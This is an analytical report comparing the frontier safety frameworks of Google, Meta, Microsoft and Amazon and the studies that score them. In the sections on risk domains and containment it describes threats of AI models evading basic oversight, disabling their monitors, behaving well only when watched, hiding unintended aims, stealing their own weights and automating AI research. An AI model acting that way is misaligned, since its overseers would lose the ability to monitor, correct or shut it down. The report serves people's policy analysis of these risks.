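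According to the passage METR quotes, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, reviews them before deployment, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The words "comply with" matter most because they allow California to penalise a company for breaking a promise it first made voluntarily, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

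New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish a framework. They must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

#### The current versions

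Google has revised its framework most often. It published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind still listed 3.1 as the latest in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both critical capability levels and the tracked capability levels that version 3.1 introduced.

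The current versions appear to be Microsoft's from February 2026 and Meta's from 7 April 2026. Meta may need to replace version 2 soon, because it gives the board only general oversight and does not mention the power over releases that Zuckerberg gave independent directors in August 2026.

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year, but the February 2025 version appears to be the latest. Its models have changed much more since then. CNA's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul* reported in July 2026 that the company was retiring most of its flagship models and preparing a new one for its annual conference. Amazon introduced a model called Ergo at the conference that December.

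### Signs of borrowing

The frameworks acknowledge some of their sources. Amazon thanks METR for feedback and cites a Frontier Model Forum brief when it explains "uplift studies", which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Google DeepMind's first footnote cites OpenAI, METR, the Frontier Model Forum, the British government and Anthropic pages, including one about complying with Senate Bill 53.

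The METR page that Google cites compares company policies, including Google's own. The influence is therefore circular, with METR summarising companies' policies and companies consulting the summary when they write the next versions.

In August 2025, METR also released a public-domain template for companies, a sample framework for an imaginary developer with blank sections to fill in (METR, 2025). METR based it mainly on the safety chapter of the EU Code and partly on its own comparison. Two companies that started from this template could produce very similar frameworks without reading each other's.

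The influence of law is clearest at Microsoft. Its change log links the 2026 revision to the EU Code, the RAISE Act and the California law. Microsoft's new definition of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, is almost identical to the Code's. The company also now reassesses a model if further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The European Commission uses the same fraction to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it.

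The second version of Meta's framework shows the influence of California's Senate Bill 53. Meta treats a model as "frontier" if training took at least 10²⁶ "integer or floating point operations", the same quantity and unit as in the law. Meta also promises to protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that appears in the law's whistleblower section.

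Meta's and Google's frameworks share some phrases. Both companies ask whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The current versions of their frameworks came out ten days apart, so the dates do not show which company used the phrase first. Both companies also promise to review their frameworks early if the frameworks' adequacy, or their own adherence to them, has been "materially undermined". The EU Code, which Meta had refused to sign, has nearly the same test, so both companies probably took the wording from it.

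Shared wording like this is strong evidence that two texts have a common source, but much weaker evidence that the companies reached the same view of the danger. Their agreement that loss of control is a severe risk would be more informative if all four had concluded this separately than if three had added the risk after regulators listed it. Wording also cannot show whether a company's staff follow the procedure when a release is running late.

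### Which risks the frameworks cover

The table compares each company's first framework with its current one. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, gives Google's original list in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. METR gives the original lists for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

| Risk domain | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | First and current | First and current | First and current | First and current |
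| Cyberattacks | First and current | First and current | First and current | First and current |
| Automated AI research | First and current | Current only | First and current | First and current |
| Autonomy | First only | Neither | First and current | Neither |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Current only | Current only | Current only | Neither |
| Harmful manipulation | Current only | Neither | Current only | Neither |
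| **Number of domains** | **4, now 5** | **2, now 4** | **4, now 6** | **3, still 3** |

Some entries involve judgement. Meta treats automated AI research as one route to loss of control, and Microsoft treats it as part of autonomy, but the table lists it separately for both. The companies' lists under "Biological and similar weapons" also differ in breadth. Google's first version covered only biosecurity, while Microsoft and Amazon covered all CBRN weapons from the start. Meta covers chemical and biological weapons but still treats nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research.

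Two domains, weapons and cyberattacks, were originally in all four companies' frameworks. Automated AI research became the third when Meta added it. On average, any two of the companies had about 2.7 domains in common at first and have about 3.7 now.

The companies' lists of domains have grown longer, which gives them more chances both to overlap and to differ. A fairer measure of convergence is the number of domains that both companies in a pair cover, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. By this measure, the average overlap across all six pairs is 69%, the same as in the first versions. Google and Meta's overlap rose from two domains out of four (50%) to four out of five (80%), while Google and Amazon's fell from three out of four (75%) to three out of five (60%).

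Among Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have all revised their frameworks, average overlap rose from 67% to 77%. Amazon did not change its framework, and its average overlap with the other three fell from 72% to 62%, so the overall average did not change. The overall average would rise if Amazon published a revision with Ergo that added loss of control.

The result also depends on the counting method and the starting date. If automated AI research counts only where a company names it in the title of a domain, all four still share only two domains and average overlap falls from 64% to 55%. The starting date matters because Google's first version is nine months older than the others. By February 2025 Google had dropped autonomy as a separate domain, and AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records the addition of deceptive alignment, the risk that a model hides aims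 its developers did not intend. If the comparison starts from that version, average overlap rises from 63% to 69%. The four lists do not become much more alike under any of these counts.

Individual additions have made the frameworks less alike in some cases and more alike in others. Google added thresholds for harmful manipulation in September 2025, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported. None of the other three companies covered that risk at the time. Microsoft added it five months later, but Meta and Amazon have not. In April 2026, Meta added loss of control, which Google and Microsoft already covered, leaving Amazon as the only company without it.

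Google's and Microsoft's frameworks now cover all four risks in the EU Code, which both companies signed. Meta did not sign, and its framework covers all of them except manipulation. Amazon signed, but its published framework covers only two. The Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office but does not always require them to publish the full text, so Amazon may have a fuller, unpublished framework.

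A company may also list a domain long before it knows how to handle it. Microsoft has no thresholds yet for loss of control or manipulation and is still researching how to test for either. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation but calls it exploratory. Meta goes further on loss of control and gives example tests, including whether a model can complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours.

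The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a similar weakness in the frameworks of five companies, including Google and Meta. It described the latest versions as fuller but with "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide. Microsoft's framework does not yet define which test result would count as dangerous for loss of control, so its rules can lead to the same decision as Meta's or Google's only by chance.

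## How the four frameworks would treat the same dangerous model

Companies that follow the same steps can still reach different decisions, because each sets its own thresholds and conditions for going ahead. Applying all four frameworks to the same two hypothetical models shows these differences. One model gives people with basic scientific training meaningful help towards a known biological weapon, and the other can do the work of an AI research team.

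### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose a company tests the first model on 200 people with basic scientific training, using harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a weapon. Of the 100 people who have only textbooks and the internet, 5 succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 who also have the model. The model has quadrupled the success rate, but four out of five people who have it still fail.

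Microsoft would probably rate this model high, the third of its four levels. That level covers "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a STEM education, in developing and delivering a known weapon. The critical level covers a model that "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person. Microsoft does not define low skill, so people with only a little scientific training could count as either low-skilled or medium-skilled.

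Meta would rate the model at least high-risk, because deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of the outcomes Meta wants to prevent, the spread of known, medium-impact biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. The rating would be critical if the model could contribute to this even before full deployment, for example because someone steals the weights. Almost any model that is dangerous after release would also be dangerous if stolen, so the choice between high and critical must depend on how likely Meta thinks a theft is, and Meta gives no figure for this.

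Google's test is based on expected harm, the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for these weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the AI policy group GovAI objected that Google does not explain how severe harm differs from the significant harm covered by its lower, tracked level. The distinction matters because only the critical level requires a safety case and comes with a recommended level of security.

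Amazon's threshold is the hardest to reach. Under its only threshold for these weapons, the model must enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" one. A 20% success rate is not reliable in the ordinary sense, so Amazon could find that the model had not reached the threshold, and its framework would then require no special safeguards. If 80 of the 100 people had succeeded, all four companies would probably have treated the model as dangerous. The word "reliably" could therefore decide whether Amazon has to act, even though the Frontier Model Forum described the industry's biological thresholds as slight variations on a single one.

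The security rules differ less. Google recommends "Security Level 2+", the second level of a scale from the research organisation RAND plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It reasons that the people who would gain most from the model probably could not carry out a more sophisticated theft. This overlooks more capable thieves who might sell or publish the weights. Microsoft wants protection against insiders and most cybercrime groups. It encrypts the weights and, for its most capable models, gives access mainly to core research, safety and security teams. Meta promises "heightened access controls" but does not name the attackers they should stop.

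| First model | Microsoft | Meta | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High, possibly critical | High, possibly critical | Critical if expected harm is severe, otherwise tracked | Probably none |
| Security | Against insiders and most cybercrime groups | Heightened access controls | Level 2+ if critical; no level named if tracked | Company-wide baseline; extra measures only above the threshold |
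| Internal use | No separate condition | No specific biological condition; Meta assesses internal risks regularly | No extra safeguards beyond security | No condition |
| Release | Safeguards must reduce risk to low or medium | Safeguards must reduce risk to moderate or lower | Remaining risk must be acceptable | No special condition below the threshold; "appropriate" safeguards above it |
| Further development | Continues unless Microsoft finds a risk it cannot mitigate | Continues if high; conditional if critical | Continues with adequate security | Continues |
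| Who decides | Executive officers or their delegates | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | An unnamed "governance function" | Senior leadership |

### The work of an AI research team

A model that automates AI research could speed up progress until a company's safety tests can't keep up. Suppose the second model can replace a ten-person team that costs $5 million a year, and that running the model costs about the same.

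Google DeepMind sets two critical levels for this danger. A model reaches the higher one, automation, if it can fully do the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at a comparable total cost. The imagined model qualifies if "any" means at least one team, but perhaps not if it means every team. The lower level, acceleration, applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. A model that has just finished training could not have reached that level, whatever its abilities.

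Microsoft's critical level requires full automation of the AI research and development pipeline "at a fraction of human labor costs", together with a major acceleration. The imagined model costs as much as the team, so it would probably be rated high rather than critical. If its running cost fell to $500,000, it would meet the cost condition but would still have to automate the whole pipeline. Amazon has no cost condition, but its threshold requires a model to replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of dangerous frontier models, so a model that does one team's work would probably fall short.

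Meta's bar is the lowest of the four. Meta asks whether a model can complete research tasks representative of a senior research engineer's work, or whether AI progress is accelerating substantially. Meta counts progress as accelerating this way when models in several fields, such as mathematics and science, reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' release. This must happen with at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Google uses almost the same phrase about acceleration but does not define it.

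If a model passes Meta's test and staff judge that it contributes substantially to a threat, they do more threat modelling and write safety cases before rating it high or critical. Critical seems the more natural rating here because it covers models whose continued development could contribute to a catastrophe, and this model's danger comes from development itself.

The gap in security is much wider than for the first model. For full automation, Google recommends Level 4, which may include isolating the weights and strengthening data-centre security. Microsoft would apply the same measures as to the first model, since it would rate both high. For a model it rated critical, Microsoft expects to add tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the system. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take about two hours at one gigabit per second and about three months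 at one megabit per second.

Google's Level 4 is a recommendation, though, and Google stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt it. Google can also accept weaker security if that security matches or exceeds what other developers use for models with similar capabilities or risks. If all its competitors used weaker protection, Google could cite that as a reason to do the same.

#### Using the model inside the company

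For this model, internal use may be more dangerous than release, because the company could use it to help develop its successor. Google counts automating AI research as "high-risk internal deployment". Before such use begins, its governance function must accept the remaining risk, with a safety case to support that decision. Further training of the same model requires only adequate security. This distinction will be hard to maintain if the model helps design its own next round of training.

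Meta counts internal use as deployment and plans to give authorities a summary of the risks where appropriate. It also tests how a model tends to behave. Its example criteria, which it may revise, include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. If the second figure is a failure rate, a model could pass while misbehaving in half the scenarios.

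Amazon tests models during training, but under its framework only public release depends on the results. Even if the second model crossed Amazon's threshold, the company could use it to build a more capable one without breaking the framework, as long as it applied the required security measures.

| Second model | Microsoft | Meta | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Probably high; critical if it cheaply automates the whole pipeline | High or critical after further analysis | Critical level for automation, if one team is enough | Probably none |
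| Security | Same as for the first model; stronger if critical | Heightened access controls | Level 4 recommended | Company-wide baseline; extra measures only above the threshold |
| Internal use | No separate condition | Counts as deployment; Meta assesses the risk | Remaining risk must be acceptable, with a safety case | No condition |
| Release | Safeguards must reduce risk to low or medium | Safeguards must reduce risk to moderate or lower | Remaining risk must be acceptable, with a safety case | No special condition below the threshold; "appropriate" safeguards above it |
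| Further development | Continues unless Microsoft finds a risk it cannot mitigate | Conditional if critical | Continues with adequate security | Continues |

The same people decide as in the first case.

### Publishing the first model's weights

None of the four frameworks outright forbids publishing the biological model's weights, even though nobody can monitor or recall them once they are downloaded. Much depends on what is already available. If a competitor has published the weights of a model with which 19 of the 100 people succeed, the new model adds 15 percentage points compared with having no AI, but only one compared with the competitor's model.

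Google DeepMind's threshold compares a model with a baseline without AI, so the competitor's model would not change the first model's rating. It could still affect whether Google accepts the remaining risk, because Google may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Another clause allows Google to set aside the recommended security measures if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

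Even with the clause about benefits, the framework separately requires that the remaining risk be acceptable. Google also warns that releasing weights may let people remove a model's safeguards, so the requirement is hard to meet if nothing comparable is available. If a competitor has already published a similar model, the two clauses together make it fairly easy for Google to justify publishing its own.

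The weakness of this argument is that it allows the race to the bottom that Anthropic's original baseline was meant to avoid. If ten companies in turn each published a model that raised the success rate by one percentage point, the rate would rise from 19% to 29%, yet each company could call its own contribution small.

Meta's treatment of the model would depend on how it plans to deploy it. For a closed model, Meta tests its safeguards against attackers who send requests designed to get past its refusals. For an open model, Meta also considers attackers who retrain it, and trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate its maximum capability. Suppose the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests normally and 60% when testers use tricks, which meets Meta's illustrative standard of 80% and 40%. If retraining then cuts its refusals to 5%, Meta could offer the model as a closed service but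 could not publish the weights.

Meta has no clause that lets the benefits of openness excuse a high risk, although it says it considers benefits when deciding how to deploy a model. On paper, Meta therefore has a stricter rule than Google on publishing a dangerous model, even though it argued hardest for openness. But Meta lets the control group in its uplift studies use existing AI models. If that group used the competitor's model, the study would show a gain of only one point, and Meta might conclude that its own model did not contribute substantially.

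Microsoft has no specific rule on publishing weights. It bases its access limits for high-risk models on the rating before safeguards, so publication would seem to break those limits even if the safeguards worked well. However, Microsoft adapts its security to how it makes a model available. When it rates a model, it also considers how much the model adds to existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models". The competitor's model could therefore lower the rating, in which case the access limits would no longer apply.

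Amazon has no such clause either. Above its threshold, it must protect the weights from anyone who might remove the safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with publishing them. Below the threshold, where the first model probably falls, nothing in its framework prevents publication. Amazon measures the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools" and gives internet search as an example, but doesn't say whether other companies' models count.

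### Meta's change from "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta's current rules are a substantial rewrite of its earlier ones. According to the second version's change log, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main test for high and critical risk. It also changed the action at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

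Meta's new test covers more models because a model only has to substantially contribute to an outcome, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in it. Under the old test, the model had to uniquely enable the outcome, defined as being "an essential controlling factor". A model can be a material factor even if the attacker could have used another product instead, which answers much of the Center for AI Policy's objection to "uniquely". The change may matter less in practice, since existing AI models can still be part of the baseline in an uplift study.

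The new action differs less from the old one than its much weaker label suggests. The first version required a stop only when Meta could not reduce the risk. Under the second, Meta may continue developing a critical model only after it has put safeguards in place and shown that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If no safeguard works, Meta has to pause development under either version. Meta also writes that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

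The second version of Meta's framework is stricter for a model that is not essential to an attack but could contribute to one while still in development. The old test would not have classed such a model as critical, so Meta could have continued. The new test classes it as critical, so Meta must wait until the safeguards work.

Meta's framework is looser in that it leaves more to judgement. Its summary table allows development to continue if risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer than the "moderate or lower" in the main text. Meta also limits its security promise for critical models to what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A model can be rated critical because Meta cannot make the planned form of release safe, so Meta might lower the rating by planning a closed release instead of an open one. That may be sensible, but outsiders could tell more easily from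 the old label what to expect.

The second version is stricter about which models it covers but gives the company more room to decide when it has done enough. The new rule could stop more projects than the old one if Meta tests its safeguards rigorously, but lenient tests could let a project continue with little more than extra paperwork.

### Rules for stopping development

Microsoft's framework contains a rule similar to Suleyman's pledge to stop. If Microsoft identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until its methods improve. This is the clearest stopping rule in the four frameworks, and it is broader than the pledge because it covers weapons and cyberattacks as well as systems that might escape human control.

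The main difference is the burden of proof. The pledge requires proof of safety, whereas the framework requires a pause only after Microsoft has identified a risk it cannot handle. Development could therefore continue under the framework if test results were unclear, especially since Microsoft has not yet set a threshold for loss of control.

Microsoft revised the framework about two months after Suleyman made the pledge, but the pledge had no obvious effect on the rules. The change log lists no new stopping rule and links the addition of loss of control to new laws and the EU Code.

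Google DeepMind has no explicit rule for halting development. It allows further development of a model above a critical level only if security is adequate, which implies that it should not keep developing a model it cannot secure. But it has several ways to judge weaker security adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarised the consequences in the two previous versions of Google's framework as mitigation plans or a suspension of deployment.

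Amazon has no rule for halting development. If its safeguards fail, it only has to delay deployment until it has better ones, which is less than it promised in Seoul.

If all four companies agreed that a biological model was dangerous and none of them could make it safe to release, all four would have to withhold it. Microsoft would also have to pause development, and so would Meta if it rated the model critical. Google could continue development with adequate security, and Amazon could continue after adding its extra security measures. The companies would differ on whether development could continue even if they agreed on every test result.

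#### Containment in the rules

Containment also requires limits on a model that the company is still developing or using internally. Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is a step towards such limits. A model reaches this level if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including in high-risk internal use, and may monitor the model's written reasoning. The GovAI commentary called the definition notably vague and said it was unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

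Meta tests whether a model can disable the systems that monitor it or behave well only when watched. It is still researching how to assess a model that steals its own weights or acquires money and computing power. Meta has no thresholds yet for these cases, which are the closest to what Suleyman means by a system running away.

Amazon's framework does not mention a model escaping control. Its strict access rules might slow such a model down, but Amazon designed them to restrict people. Microsoft, where Suleyman made containment a central idea, has the clearest duty to stop but no working test for the danger he fears most. Google has no such duty, but its rules for using a powerful model internally are the most developed of the four.

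### Which differences matter

Some differences are only in wording. Microsoft writes of "meaningful" help, Amazon of "material" help and Meta of a "substantial" contribution, but none defines its term with a number. Microsoft's requirement that safeguards bring risk down to "low or medium" is much the same as Meta's "moderate or lower". For the biological model, Google and Microsoft also ask for security against roughly the same attackers, despite the different names.

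Other short phrases do change the decision. Without the word "reliably", Amazon would have to treat the first model as dangerous. Without the condition about labour costs, Microsoft would be more likely to rate a fully automated research pipeline as critical while it was still expensive to run.

The companies also differ on what to do when a test is inconclusive. Suppose the biological study has only 20 people in each group, and 3 succeed with the model compared with 1 without it. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Amazon's duties begin when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed the threshold, so this result would probably not trigger them. Google's alert thresholds are meant to trigger earlier, and this result could lead Google to investigate further. It would usually respond by adding safeguards, but it may raise the alert threshold instead if it judges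 that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable.

Inconclusive results are already a practical problem. Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its safety summary, could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Meta's provisional "high" rating for cyber risk blocks the planned deployment until the harder tests are complete. For some loss-of-control tests, Meta is also concerned if it cannot rule out the dangerous ability. A company with this rule would hold back some models that Amazon could release on the same evidence.

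It is harder to judge how much the choice of decision-maker matters. At Amazon, the report of a dangerous result goes to the head of the model team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers before senior leadership decides. At Meta, one passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. It is therefore unclear whether the Chief AI Officer could approve a release over the director's objection. At Google, it is unclear who could block a release, as the GovAI commentary also noted.

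## Studies that compare and score safety frameworks

Three groups of researchers have compared companies' safety frameworks. Their findings seem to conflict but can all be right, because the groups measured different things. METR found nearly all the same elements in the frameworks of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave each of the four only about a fifth of the available marks. A third group concluded that companies' thresholds differ too much for outsiders to compare them easily. None of the studies measured whether the four companies' frameworks have become more similar.

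### A checklist of common elements

METR's December 2025 review records which of nine elements appear in the policies of twelve companies.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | None of the four |
| Security for model weights | 11 | None of the four |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None of the four |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | None of the four |
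| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | None of the four |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | None of the four |
| Accountability | 12 | None of the four |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 | None of the four |

Google, Meta and Microsoft have all nine elements and Amazon has eight, for a total of 35 out of 36. The other eight companies have 54 out of 72, or 75%. On this measure, the four companies are almost identical and more alike than the industry as a whole.

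Amazon is missing only one element, a rule for halting development. This is one of the largest practical differences between the four, but the checklist gives it the same weight as a missing promise to update the policy.

METR set out to describe what the policies have in common, and a list of common elements will make companies look similar. The list omits, for example, whether a company may judge its own risk relative to competitors, although several frameworks allow this. METR warns that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially.

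### Scoring the commitments

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies for SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governing the whole process.

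Each framework receives one of seven scores on each criterion: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. One criterion is whether a company describes the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Google scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something. A company gets no credit for good practices that it describes outside its framework.

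| | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Median of all 12 | Best practices of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21% | 20% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 27% | 21% | 13% | 16% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 20% | 27% | 28% | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 15% | 12% | 25% | 21% | 20% | 75% |

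The overall score is the average of the four areas. Microsoft's, for example, is (7 + 13 + 28 + 25) ÷ 4, or about 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian AI company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a high standard to show how far AI companies are behind industries that have managed serious risks for decades. A score of 18% does not mean that a framework removes 18% of the danger or is 18% finished.

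The order of the four companies means little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising a company's score on one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to its overall score. Three such changes would put Google ahead of Meta. The actual weights vary, but the scorers accept that reasonable people could disagree about individual scores.

Frameworks with similar totals can still differ in their details. On average, any two of the four companies differ by about 1.8 points overall, but by about 7.5 points within the separate areas. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures, the highest of all twelve, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards, while Meta scored 10%. Microsoft scored 50% for internal audit, where Meta and Amazon scored zero. Meta had the highest score of the twelve, 41%, for working out how an AI model could lead to a disaster.

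#### What the 54% means

Stelling and colleagues calculated how well a company could score by copying its competitors. A company that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The researchers treat this as evidence that companies could promise much more than they do, although a promise that suits one company might not work at another.

The gap between Anthropic's 34% and the combined 54% also shows that different companies lead on different criteria. Suppose a study scores two companies on two criteria. If both companies score 25% on each criterion, their totals are 25% and so is the combined best. If one company scores 50% and 0% while the other scores 0% and 50%, their totals are still 25%, but the combined best is 50%.

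This is only a rough measure of difference. Choosing the highest of twelve scores every time captures generous scoring errors as well as real differences. Because the figure covers all twelve companies, it cannot show how much of the difference is among Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Companies can also resemble each other in what they leave out. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, and none scored above 10% on searching for unknown kinds of risk. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort to find new categories of risk, but OpenAI later dropped this commitment, which made its framework more like the others.

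### Putting thresholds on a common scale

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of the four companies, only Google is in their study. They argue that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often test for them in ways outsiders cannot check. A company with a weak threshold can then claim to be as careful as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to weaken theirs.

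Their solution is a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds for themselves. The method is easiest to follow for automated AI research, where all three companies are worried about AI speeding up its own progress but describe the danger differently:

- Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would.
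- OpenAI's is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with this pace continuing for several months.
- Google's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure.

If a normal year's progress is one unit, Anthropic's threshold is two units in a year, one more than normal. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the normal rate for several months. If "several months" means three, that is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 units instead of 0.25, the same extra progress as Anthropic's. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold represents two extra units. Google's wording is vague enough to fit either.

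Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They chose this rate, which is OpenAI's, because reaching it takes a more advanced AI system, so a company that accepts its own threshold should readily accept this one.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The calculation divides the improvement between two of a company's leading models by the time between their releases:

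*rate = (new score − old score) ÷ time between releases*

A model crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the company's earlier rate and the two releases are at least three months apart.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, scored 161 in April 2026, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year. Between two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose 16 points in 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year. Progress had become about 2.7 times as fast, so Mythos did not cross the common threshold. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, so these figures are approximate.

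The example also shows how permissive the common threshold is. Progress at 2.7 times the earlier rate is faster than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Over 134 days, it adds only about 0.6 units of progress, less than the one unit that a full year of doubling would add. But Anthropic's threshold also applies if the company *expects* progress to double and thinks automation may be a major cause. Anthropic might therefore have to act on a rate of progress that would not meet the common threshold.

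A faster rate also doesn't show that AI caused the improvement, since a company might have used more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress could justify more safeguards whatever its cause. Another limitation is that the calculation measures only improvement that took place before the new model was available to help with research.

The common threshold would be harder to extend to Amazon, whose own threshold depends on whether a model can replace researchers and does not mention the speed of progress.

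#### Weapons and cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues found that the three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons had much the same meaning, but called this agreement "only textual". Anthropic had said in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold, and that it would probably revise the threshold's wording.

Anterola and colleagues could not turn these thresholds into a usable number. No single existing test covers every step from planning to attack, is still difficult for the best models, and has been checked by several independent groups.

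Cyberattacks are a clearer case of companies responding differently to similar abilities. In tests reported in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 out of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos completed the same attack in 6 out of 10 attempts in a later evaluation, but Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered nothing under that policy.

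### Why the findings are compatible

Three hypothetical companies all mention halting development. The first says it may consider a halt if a model seems dangerous. The second promises to halt if half of a group of novices can complete a dangerous task with the model's help, and the third promises to halt if a tenth can.

METR's checklist would record the same element for all three companies. SaferAI would give a low score to the company that "may consider" a halt, but could give the other two the same high score. Only a comparison of thresholds would show that one of those two tolerates a success rate five times as high as the other.

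METR lists Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Amazon, as having conditions for halting development. On SaferAI's criterion for such a policy, Meta scored 50%, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 25% or less. SaferAI therefore puts Google in the same low range as Amazon, although only Google is on METR's list.

Some disagreements are harder to explain. Microsoft has the clearest stopping rule of the four, yet it scored lower than Meta. SaferAI's criterion requires a pause when safeguards fall short of a level defined in advance, so Microsoft's short, general promise may earn little credit. Even recording whether an element is present involves judgement. Elon Musk's xAI is missing from METR's list on halting development, but it shares the highest score on SaferAI's criterion because it says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

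None of the three studies measures how well the safeguards work. A company could score well with SaferAI for defining a clear threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also break its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on the test results it had promised to share.

AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard that also considers companies' wider safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues, whose own scores put Meta one point ahead. They explain that other ratings include safety research and reports on individual models, while they give credit for explicit promises. The two scales are not directly comparable, but companies with nearly equal scores for their frameworks can receive very different ratings for what they do.

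### Change over time

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. Of the four companies discussed here, only Google had one before that year. Companies have therefore converged in adopting frameworks, but this count doesn't measure whether the frameworks' contents have become more alike.

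METR's two reviews don't show this either, because they cover different groups of companies. In August 2024, all three policies METR examined had capability thresholds. In December 2025, 9 of 12 did. The original three companies still had thresholds, so the share fell only because three of the companies added to the review had none.

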